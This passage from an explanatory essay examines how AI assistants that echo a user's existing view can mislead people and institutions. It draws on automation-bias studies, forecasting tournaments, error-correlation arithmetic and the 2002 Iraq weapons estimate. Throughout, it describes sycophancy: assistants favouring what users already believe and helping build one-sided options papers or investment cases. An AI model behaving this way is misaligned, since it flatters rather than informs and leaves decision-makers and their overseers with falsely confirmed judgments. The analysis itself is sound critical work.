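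This looks a lot like an echo, but the same clinicians' scores rose from 75% to 82%, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified. The 3% is also an imperfect baseline, because clinicians who had just read the AI's list may have deliberately added other possibilities. Everett and colleagues did this analysis after the trial and didn't test whether the repeated diagnoses raised confidence.

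Nobody seems to have tested the last step, in which a later reader counts the echo as a second source. There is good evidence that assistants lean toward stated beliefs and that people give machines too much weight, but the combined effect on an institution is still an inference. The usual automation bias experiment is poorly suited to measuring this effect because it counts how often people act on bad advice or abandon their own answer for the machine's. A person who receives an echo keeps her answer and becomes surer of it, so researchers would need to record her confidence as well as her choice.

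### What a reviewer would miss

Reviewers probably look hardest where sources disagree or a fact seems wrong. The chief's page has neither problem. It matches her view, and it will also match the view of any colleague who expects a withdrawal and asks a similar question. All its facts are true, so its only fault is what it leaves out.

A reviewer who assumes that a capable assistant would have mentioned any serious objection is making something like an omission error, because he takes the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged, which is a little worrying. However, the training was about gauges on a screen, so the result may not apply well to arguments in a memo.

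Asking for sources may not help much either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with citations. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer and could then revise their own. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did.

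The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have come from harder questions. Still, the physicians had read the sources and explicitly judged them, which is more than many reviewers do. A source can support the sentence that cites it without supporting the forecast. If the chief's page cited a central bank report on the rival's currency, a reviewer could confirm that the report was accurate and become more convinced of a withdrawal. To detect that the AI had echoed the chief's belief, he would need to see her prompt, and preferably the AI's answer to a neutral version of it.

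### Why general distrust is not a remedy

People may trust machines too much, but they also ignore a lot of good advice, so telling staff to trust machines less could lead them to ignore more of it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were wrong when the AI was right adopted its answer only 64% of the time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that wasn't significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls sobering for supporters of human–AI collaboration. Some physicians may have disregarded correct suggestions, while others may not have known how to ask for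 them.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public in the West Point experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to be even stronger evidence, but it is probably misleading because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI merely agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who keeps a correct answer in such a trial hasn't rejected any advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis has 516.

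Overriding an automated system when it is correct can be as deadly as following it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Automation bias is not inevitable in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and the notes of those who didn't, which suggests that physicians weren't copying the assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Officials who must defend their estimates may therefore be less prone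 to it, though accountability could also make them keener to find support for those estimates.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study would have done worse if they had ignored the AI. Using it, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The chief is also unlikely to distrust everything her assistant writes equally. Because she already has reasons to expect a withdrawal, she may find it easy to dismiss an objection as a machine's mistake and hard to see anything wrong with a page that agrees with her. If the assistant is sycophantic, she should give its objections more weight than its agreement, because they are more informative.

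## Forecasting teams and the cost of a shared adviser

An institution can also protect itself against one person's mistake by combining several people's forecasts. The errors partly cancel, provided people don't all make the same ones. If every analyst consults the same assistant, their errors become more alike, so the combined forecast may get worse even as each analyst's forecast improves.

Analysts can still benefit from influencing one another. In the largest experiments on forecasting world events, people who worked in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone.

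### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters. The project had thousands of volunteers, enough to run experiments on them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012.

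The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, teams had up to 15 members, who talked on a website. The 60 best forecasters from the first year formed five elite teams of 12. The researchers chose these superforecasters for their records, so the elite teams' scores reflect talent as well as teamwork.

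The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures in the table are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
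| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, people with only training scored 8% better than untrained people working alone, people with only a team scored 18% better, and people with both scored 28% better. Teams helped throughout, but the second-year effect of training was statistically significant only in the middle period.

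In the first year, a third group worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. This group was more accurate than people who worked alone without seeing it and less accurate than people in teams. Seeing other people's forecasts therefore helped, and discussing the reasons behind them seems to have helped more.

These are averages of individual scores, but an institution acts on a combined forecast. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites figures from the project's organisers showing that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, but that ordinary teams beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that pooling the forecasts of people who work alone captures much of the benefit of a team.

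Members of a team can also make the same mistake. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the question as yes. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Their low forecasts may still have been reasonable, since one surprising outcome can't show that they weren't.

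### What the teams did

The project's organisers tried to guard against the dangers of group discussion. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) list several in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, including pressure to conform, factions, and a habit of discussing mainly what everyone already knows. The organisers therefore gave team members extra lessons in explaining forecasts and criticising them constructively.

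Each member entered a separate forecast, so a team never had to agree on one. In the first year, the website didn't systematically display teammates' forecasts, which made it easier for members to form their own first. But the rules allowed members to share their forecasts, so the forecasts were not always independent.

Members of the elite teams shared more news and asked one another more questions than other forecasters did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams and 1.4 among people working alone. Updating mattered a lot, because forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made near the end, and many forecasters who were certain early on never revised.

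Public leader boards showed the best 10% of forecasters in each condition, and teams could compare their scores with those of other teams. Payment didn't depend on accuracy, so people competed only for status.

Nobody can say how much each practice contributed, because the researchers randomly assigned people to teams and membership came with all the practices together. Members who commented more were slightly more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but keen people may both comment more and forecast better. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) analysed the text of team discussions and found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities, though these findings are also correlational.

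### Less bias, more information or less noise

A shared adviser could affect a team's accuracy in several ways, and a statistical model of the tournament helps separate them. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides what determines a forecaster's accuracy into the three parts named in its title and illustrates them with coin flips. For example, a forecaster might be asked for the probability that two flips of a fair coin will both come up heads, which is 25%.

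If she wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%. Her forecasts will be too high on average, which is bias. If someone tells her how the first flip landed, she will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts now vary between rounds, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. If someone instead tells her the result of an unrelated flip and she mistakes it for the first, she will switch between 50% and 0% just as often, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

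Satopää and colleagues estimated the three parts from forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. They defined bias as a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance that the status quo would change. The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
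| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Teams instead of working alone, both trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams instead of trained ordinary teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounted for the largest part of the improvement every time. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to remove biases and had expected superforecasters to excel at spotting clues that others missed. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues suggest this was because they had warned teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. They acknowledge that their noise term could include systematic errors that the model leaves out.

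The model counts overconfidence as noise, so an AI assistant that makes all its users more confident in what they already believed would add noise. The model also counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, whether or not forecasters share it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging can only remove noise that differs from person to person, so if the planning chief's mistake about the border spreads to 20 analysts, the average of their forecasts will contain it too.

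### Groupthink and its tests

The psychologist Irving Janis developed the best-known theory of how groups come to share a mistake. He studied foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and proposed that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. Such a group considers few options, doesn't re-examine the one it prefers, ignores facts that count against that option and makes no plans in case it fails.

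The evidence for this theory is mixed. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the founding studies examined a handful of historical cases, in which it is hard to isolate the effect of any one cause. Most experiments gave groups of strangers a single task, so they had no chance to learn from their mistakes. In 1992, Tetlock and four coauthors rated historical accounts of government decisions and found that faulty procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink but that the closeness of the group did not.

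In 1996, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer reviewed experiments that compared the biases of groups and individuals. According to Horowitz and colleagues' summary of the review, groups were less biased than individuals in some experiments but more biased in most. If members already lean the same way, discussion tends to strengthen that leaning, whether or not it is right.

The more cooperative teams in the tournament did better, which counts against the simplest version of Janis's theory. But the volunteers had no superior to please or policy to defend, so a ministry can't assume that its committees would do as well.

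A shared assistant could produce the same result even if team members don't seek unanimity. Twenty analysts who never meet will make similar mistakes if they all rely on one source. A manager who looked for signs of groupthink, such as members holding back their doubts, would find none.

### When influence helps a group

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see one another's answers but don't discuss them. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate geographical facts and crime figures for Switzerland, five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw the average of their group's answers, some saw every answer and some saw none.

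The students who saw others' answers became more confident as their estimates converged, but the groups' collective estimates did not reliably improve. In a published reply, the psychologist Simon Farrell showed that individual estimates in the same data had become more accurate. Both findings can be true, because a person with a wild guess becomes more accurate by moving toward the average, even if the average does not change.

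Later experiments found that social influence can also improve the group average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, let people revise numerical estimates after seeing those of their neighbours in an online network. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average became more accurate, because people with worse first estimates tended to revise more. When everyone could see the estimate of one central person, the average moved toward that estimate, and became more accurate only if this also moved it toward the true value.

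Face-to-face discussion can do better still. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires general knowledge questions. The participants then formed groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers. But these questions had known answers, so someone in the group might have known a relevant fact, which is less likely when a group is forecasting a rival's intentions.

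An assistant that a whole ministry consults is like the person at the centre of the network. It can improve the analysts' average forecast if it has information they lack, but it can also pull all their forecasts toward its own error.

### What an average of similar forecasts is worth

A standard formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose n forecasters are equally good and none is biased, so that each one's error has the same variance, s², which is the average squared error. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The variance of the error in their average is

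s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

If r is 0, this is s²/n, and the average of 20 forecasts has one-twentieth of the error variance of a single forecast. If r is 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145, so the 20 forecasts are worth only about seven independent ones (1/0.145 ≈ 6.9). If r is 0.5, they are worth about two, and hiring more people hardly helps, because even a million forecasts would be worth no more than two independent ones.

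Suppose 20 analysts in the chief's ministry forecast how fast the rival's military budget will grow next year. Their errors are independent and have a variance of 1, so a typical error is one percentage point. The average of their forecasts has an error variance of 1/20 = 0.05.

The ministry then buys an AI model with an error variance of 0.36, which makes it much more accurate than any single analyst. Each analyst now averages her own estimate with the model's. Giving a source half the weight multiplies its error variance by a quarter, so an analyst's error variance falls from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.34. But when the ministry averages all 20 forecasts, the analysts' own errors mostly cancel, while the model's error remains because it is the same in every forecast. The variance of the average is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.36 ≈ 0.10, about twice what it was without the model.

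If the assistant instead repeats the view of a leader whose error variance is 1, the average does much worse.

| What the ministry does | Error variance of one analyst | Error variance of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Averages 20 unaided analysts | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Averages 20 analysts who each give half weight to the good model | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Averages 20 analysts who each give half weight to the leader's view | 0.50 | 0.26 |
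| Averages 20 unaided analysts, then adds the good model once | 1.00 | 0.044 |

The last row has the lowest final error because the model's forecast counts only once. The best weight for a source is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance. That value is 20 for the analysts' average and about 2.8 for the model, so the model should get about 12% of the total weight. It got 50% when each analyst consulted it separately.

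The analysts have acted reasonably. An analyst who cared only about her own accuracy should give the model 74% of the weight, which would cut her error variance to 0.26. But if all 20 did so, the error variance of their average forecast would rise to 0.20. A manager who scored the analysts one by one would see large improvements and might mistakenly recommend the model to everyone. The biased assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment could have led to the same mistake.

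#### Analysts who already share their mistakes

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the analysts start out independent. Analysts in one ministry read the same cables and have often had the same training. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their unaided average then has an error variance of 0.335, and giving half weight to the good model reduces it to 0.17. The model helps because its errors are independent of the analysts' shared errors. With this example's figures, it improves the average whenever the correlation between the analysts' errors is above about 0.07.

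So a good shared model could easily be worth having in a real ministry. The case for a model that echoes the leader is much weaker. If the analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, giving half weight to the leader's view leaves the variance of the average forecast almost unchanged, even if the leader's errors are uncorrelated with theirs. A leader who reads the same cables as the analysts probably shares some of their errors, which would increase the variance.

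The formula also leaves out errors caused by events that nobody could have foreseen, such as an earthquake that forces the rival to cut its military budget. No method of pooling forecasts can remove these errors.

### An echo of each analyst or an echo of the leader

An assistant that repeats each analyst's own view makes the analysts on a team more confident, but they go on disagreeing with one another. If it instead repeats an official view to all of them, their differences shrink or disappear.

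The first kind may do little harm to an average of numerical estimates. An analyst who expects the military budget to grow by 4% and hears that 4% sounds right will still say 4%, and the analysts' errors will cancel as before.

Probabilities are more vulnerable because confidence is part of the forecast. Suppose 14 of the 20 analysts put the chance of a withdrawal at 60% and six put it at 40%, so the average is 54%. Each asks an assistant for support, receives three arguments for the outcome he already favours and multiplies his odds on that outcome by 8. The 14 rise to 92% and the six fall to 8%. The average is now 67% and the median has risen from 60% to 92%, although nobody has learned anything about the rival. The disagreement is at least still visible, and a committee that sees forecasts of both 8% and 92% has good reason to ask how the analysts reached them.

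The second kind of echo hides the warning. It could happen if the ministry's assistant finds the chief's memo while searching internal documents, or if analysts paste the memo into their requests. In the military budget example, analysts who give half weight to the leader's view differ from one another only half as much as before. A committee that assumed they were independent would infer from this close agreement that the error variance of their average was about 0.25/20 = 0.0125, when the true figure is 0.26, about 21 times as large.

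Hidden overlap also undermines more sophisticated pooling methods. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes gains of roughly 10% each to training and teamwork, and a further 35% over plain averaging to better statistical pooling. An important part of the pooling method was extremising, which moves the average away from 50%. If many people reach 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence may justify 90%.

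How far to extremise depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues' later review, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023), reports that the project's large crowd of independent forecasters needed a lot of extremising and its ordinary teams needed less. The superforecaster teams needed none, because their members had already shared what they knew.

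If 20 analysts all forecast 70% after reading the same assistant's answer, their forecasts may look independent in the ministry's records. A statistician might then move the combined forecast to 90%. If the right probability is 70%, this worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score as always forecasting 50%. To avoid this, the statistician needs to know who consulted the assistant and what it told them.

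### Whether different models make different mistakes

The available measurements suggest that giving a ministry's analysts models from several companies would restore less independence than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as their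 capabilities improve.

Different models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from dozens of models to open-ended requests. When 25 of them wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. If a planning staff uses several models to imagine how a crisis might develop, the models may all leave out the same scenario.

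Neither kind of measurement gives a value for r in forecasting. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, and people would share that error too. Agreement between creative answers is even weaker evidence of whether two models would misjudge a rival in the same direction.

Forecasting systems can make the same errors when they share evidence, instructions or forecasts. *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026) reports interviews with builders of prizewinning forecasting bots. The tournament gave every builder a template that gathered news from a single service, told the model to act as a professional forecaster and averaged the answers of several models. Builders could change all of this, but those who kept the defaults would have had much the same evidence and instructions. The bots also published their forecasts and reasons where other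 entrants could read them. Outside such tournaments, models that follow the same market price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, will share any error in that price.

Combining models is still worthwhile because it removes the part of the error that differs between them, even if that part is small. Cassi's system combines models, and Dhawka and colleagues cite earlier work in which the pooled forecasts of several models rivalled those of a human crowd.

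Asking one model the same question many times is a weaker substitute, because it removes only the variation, or noise, between that model's own answers. The amount of noise may depend on how the developer trained the model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applied the bias, information and noise model to versions of a language model trained to forecast under different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score gained more from information than any other version, and little from lower noise. Lower noise helped the version trained on a logarithmic score much more. Two of the other versions became noisier than the original model.

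A ministry could estimate r, the correlation between its own assistants' errors, by having them answer the same resolved questions. Until then, it should be cautious about counting their forecasts separately. If r is 0.5, three assistants' forecasts are worth one and a half independent ones, and they may be worth less if all three assistants have read the chief's memo.

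## How agreement is rewarded in intelligence, policy and company planning

Human advisers also echo the people they advise. When a leader has to judge advice before the outcome is known, agreeing with her is a sensible way to get ahead. Developers reward agreement in much the same way when they train an assistant on users' ratings. The 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons shows in unusual detail how doubts can disappear before they reach senior leaders. No public evidence shows that a sycophantic assistant has changed an official estimate, though one commentator has suggested that AI misled American planners before the 2026 war with Iran.

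### Guessing the boss's opinion

The planning chief has to appraise her analysts every year, before most of their forecasts have resolved. An obvious shortcut is to compare their conclusions with her own. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that rewards based on a supervisor's judgment, which firms use to make people work harder, also give people a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion.

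Suppose the rival is equally likely to withdraw or stay. The chief reads such crises correctly 60% of the time, and an analyst who does his research is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), which is 54% of the time. An analyst who skips the research and tosses a coin agrees with her 50% of the time, so a bonus for agreement rewards research only slightly. But an analyst who can guess the chief's opinion correctly 90% of the time gets the bonus that often by reporting his guess.

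The chief then gets her own opinion back. If she mistakes it for research, she gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, and her confidence rises from 60% to 78%, though it should hardly change.

These numbers are illustrative, and the incentive disappears if the analyst can't tell what the chief thinks. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, to keep its staff honest, and that the desire to conform probably makes decisions more centralised. That makes sense, because a leader gains little by delegating to people who repeat her opinion.

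### A gamble that usually pays off

The chief could instead wait and reward her advisers according to how things turn out. Axelrod and Page show in *Rational Sycophants and Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that this can fail too.

Suppose a minister proposes a show of force at the border that has a 95% chance of gaining the country 1 unit and a 5% chance of losing it 40 units. Its expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05, so the country would be better off without it. An adviser who supports it earns one point of credit if it goes well and one point of blame if it goes badly. His expected reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so he has an incentive to support the plan even if he knows that its expected value to the country is negative.

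Axelrod and Page describe an adviser they call a rational sycophant. He gets as much blame for a failure as credit for a success, but the blame is the same whether the plan loses 1 unit or 40. He therefore has an incentive to endorse a plan whose typical outcome is good, even when its average outcome is bad.

The minister will have trouble detecting that the adviser backed a bad gamble. The adviser's plan succeeds 95% of the time, and a sound plan that fails once in a thousand times succeeds 99.9% of the time. A success is therefore only 0.999/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as probable under the sound plan, so it is almost no evidence of which kind of plan the adviser backed. Even ten successes in a row are only about 1.65 times as probable under sound plans, and an adviser who backs ten of the bad gambles has a 60% chance of a perfect record.

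Scoring the adviser's forecasts wouldn't help either. If he gives each plan a 95% chance of success and 95% of them succeed, he is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score doesn't measure how much each outcome matters, so the minister also has to ask what happens when the other 5% fail.

According to Michigan Ross' *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'*, the paper cites the Challenger disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a faulty ignition switch. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody knows what odds the advisers privately assigned.

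Axelrod and Page recommend judging advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning instead of by outcomes. But a leader may find reasoning more coherent when it reaches her own conclusion, which brings back the problem Prendergast described. Axelrod and Page also suggest a formal procedure that includes worst-case scenarios. This seems safer because advisers would have to include the loss of 40 whatever the leader thinks.

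### An assistant rated before the outcome

Neither paper models an AI assistant, so applying them to one is reasoning by analogy. In March, a rater may have to choose between two answers about whether the rival will leave by 30 June. She can check the facts in each answer, but she has little besides her own opinion to judge the forecast by. She is in the position of Prendergast's supervisor, and training the assistant on her choices favours answers that match what she thinks, even if the assistant has no career and no wish to please.

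In one respect, an AI adviser trained on user ratings has worse incentives than the rational sycophant, who takes the blame in the 5% of cases that end badly. A rating given in March can't penalize the AI for what happens in June. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, an article for company managers, likewise notes that during training, approval is easier to measure than whether advice led to a good decision.

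Training on old forecasting questions with known answers would reward accuracy rather than agreement, but a user who asks only whether a plan will probably work could still get a correct "yes" even if the plan is a terrible gamble. The analogy also doesn't predict how sycophantic a given assistant will be, since some models barely echo their users in conversation despite these incentives.

### How the Iraq estimate lost its doubts

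In October 2002, as Congress prepared to debate war, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. They wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found almost none of this, although the agencies had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

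Several official inquiries traced the errors through the agencies' procedures. They include the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq.

#### Tasking and drafting

The WMD Commission remarked that the estimate's title, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, already implied its conclusion. The search for evidence also assumed that Iraq had the weapons. The Senate committee found no guidance directing the people who ran human sources to focus on whether Iraq had them. They were instructed to find out how much Iraq was making and where it hid its stocks. The chief made the same mistake when she asked her assistant to "assess why" the rival would back down, rather than whether it would.

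The analysts writing the estimate had about three weeks for work that normally takes months, so they began with language from existing papers. *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), a review by former senior intelligence officers, found that reusing earlier work was normal. Such estimates consist mainly of judgments from earlier papers, usually compiled by the analysts who made those judgments.

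The Senate committee used the word "layering" for building an assessment mainly on previous judgments, with little new reporting. It accepted that analysts often need to do this, but found that they had failed to carry forward the uncertainty in the earlier judgments. In one case, analysts had judged that the presence of a certain tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. This was the main basis for their judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgment was in turn the main basis for judging that Iraq had resumed production and held as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent, but readers of the estimate couldn't tell how heavily this figure depended on the truck.

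Suppose each of the three judgments had a 70% chance of being right if the one before it was right. The chance that all three were right would then be only 0.7³ ≈ 34%. Iraq might still have had the weapons even if an earlier judgment was wrong, but a reader who saw only the last judgment and its 70% would have thought the argument about twice as strong as it was.

#### Coordination

Analysts from the agencies argued over the draft in a single all-day meeting. The organisers skipped the usual panel of outside experts, and one senior official later told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

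The agencies' agreement on Iraq's nuclear programme was weaker than it looked. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Without the tubes, it would not have concluded that the programme had restarted. The Department of Energy, which knew more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were for something else but considered Iraq's other purchases enough evidence of a restart. If both agencies were right to doubt each other's evidence, neither the tubes nor the other purchases supported the conclusion. Readers could not see this from the estimate's wording, which was that "most agencies" believed the programme had restarted.

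Agencies could dissent, as the Air Force did in a footnote arguing that Iraq's small drones were probably not for spreading biological weapons. The Senate committee judged that the footnote reflected the evidence better than the main text did.

#### Summary

The full estimate was 90 pages long, so many readers relied on the short list of Key Judgments at the front. Officials were also preparing a public paper on the subject, and in trying to make the two consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the Key Judgments. The CIA's John McLaughlin, quoted in PBS's *Intelligence Failures Background Report*, said that publishing the Key Judgments without enough caveats was a significant error.

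The president's daily briefings exaggerated the certainty further. The WMD Commission found that frequent reports on one topic made claims seem confirmed, even when the reports all came from the same source. An official's interest could increase the number of reports, because agencies often answered one reader's follow-up questions with new briefings that also went to others.

Kerr and colleagues found that CIA reports often described the same source in different ways, so analysts believed that several people had confirmed a story. Foreign intelligence services could also unknowingly rely on the same source, so that when they shared their conclusions, each seemed to support the others. The deputy minister who counts the chief and her assistant as two sources would make the same mistake.

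#### Whether analysts were rewarded for agreeing

Some CIA analysts working on Iraq were probably rewarded for agreement. Analysts at the agency's weapons centre told the WMD Commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. After the invasion of Iraq, two analysts who pressed for reassessments had to leave the centre. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure for the CIA's whole analysis directorate was 23%, so the problem was not limited to Iraq.

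But Prendergast's theory is about people who say things they don't believe, and the analysts insisted that they had believed the estimate. The Senate committee blamed groupthink. It found that nobody had used the agencies' formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocacy, which Israel adopted after failing to foresee the 1973 attack.

Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had raised undue politicisation as a possible cause. SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes that the WMD Commission was not authorised to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence.

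Pressure on intelligence analysts seems to have been most dangerous when nobody noticed it. Kerr and colleagues compare two questions about Iraq. Officials repeatedly asked analysts for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and the analysts searched hard but kept to their view that the two had no operational relationship. On weapons, the analysts already agreed with the officials, so any pressure only reinforced their view.

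A language model could repeat the errors of 2002 much faster. It can turn twelve old papers into a draft within minutes, and it may drop qualifiers such as "we assess" when it shortens the draft. It could also trace a figure of 500 tons back to evidence about a truck, but only if someone asks it to and the older papers record their sources.

### Options papers for a known preference

Policymakers can prefer convenient analysis even when the analysts are honest. Kerr and colleagues found that American officials were receptive to the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons but apparently paid little attention to the largely correct intelligence on how Iraq would fare after Saddam Hussein.

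Staff can also cater to a minister's preference when they write an options paper, which sets out several courses of action for her. If they know that she wants to reinforce the border, they can present that option alongside two alternatives that nobody would choose. Every sentence in the paper may be true, but the minister may still believe wrongly that she has compared three serious options.

The staff may do this even if they don't want to flatter her. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who wants the same project as the leader but doesn't share her interest in an outside option, such as doing nothing. If the staff think quiet talks would work slightly better than reinforcement but are harder to defend, they may recommend reinforcement because they fear the minister would reject talks and do nothing. She then gets the option that looks better to her,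 although both she and the staff would have been happier with talks.

An AI assistant can make an options paper that favors one choice quicker to write and harder to question. A request to "draft an options paper that leads to reinforcement" has a built-in premise that reinforcement is the right choice, and models lean furthest toward the user on requests of this kind. The minister who reads the paper doesn't see the request or the options that the assistant left out.

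### Investment cases built on the sponsor's assumptions

In a company, the person who wants a project often supplies the assumptions for its forecast. Suppose the head of a division asks an AI assistant to build the case for a $100 million factory. He tells it that the factory will earn $13 million in its first year, that earnings will grow by 8% a year over its ten-year life, and that the company discounts future earnings at 10% a year. The assistant correctly calculates that these earnings are worth $109 million today, $9 million more than the factory costs. If earnings grew by 4% a year instead, they would be worth only $93 million, and the company would lose $7 million.

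The finance department can check every formula without finding a mistake. The weak point is the 8%, which came from the person who wants the factory. Once head office copies his sales forecast into the company's budget, it looks like any other figure in the table, much like the judgments that lost their caveats in 2002.

TechTarget describes the same risk in acquisitions, where an advocate of the deal chooses the evidence and then asks an AI model to justify the deal. It also warns that a model may make favourable assumptions about a business unit the user calls "core" and cautious ones about a unit the user calls "legacy". Both are plausible examples rather than measured results.

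TechTarget cites a Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, half of chief executives believed their jobs depended on a successful AI strategy. Those chief executives are unlikely to ask a neutral question about whether to invest in AI.

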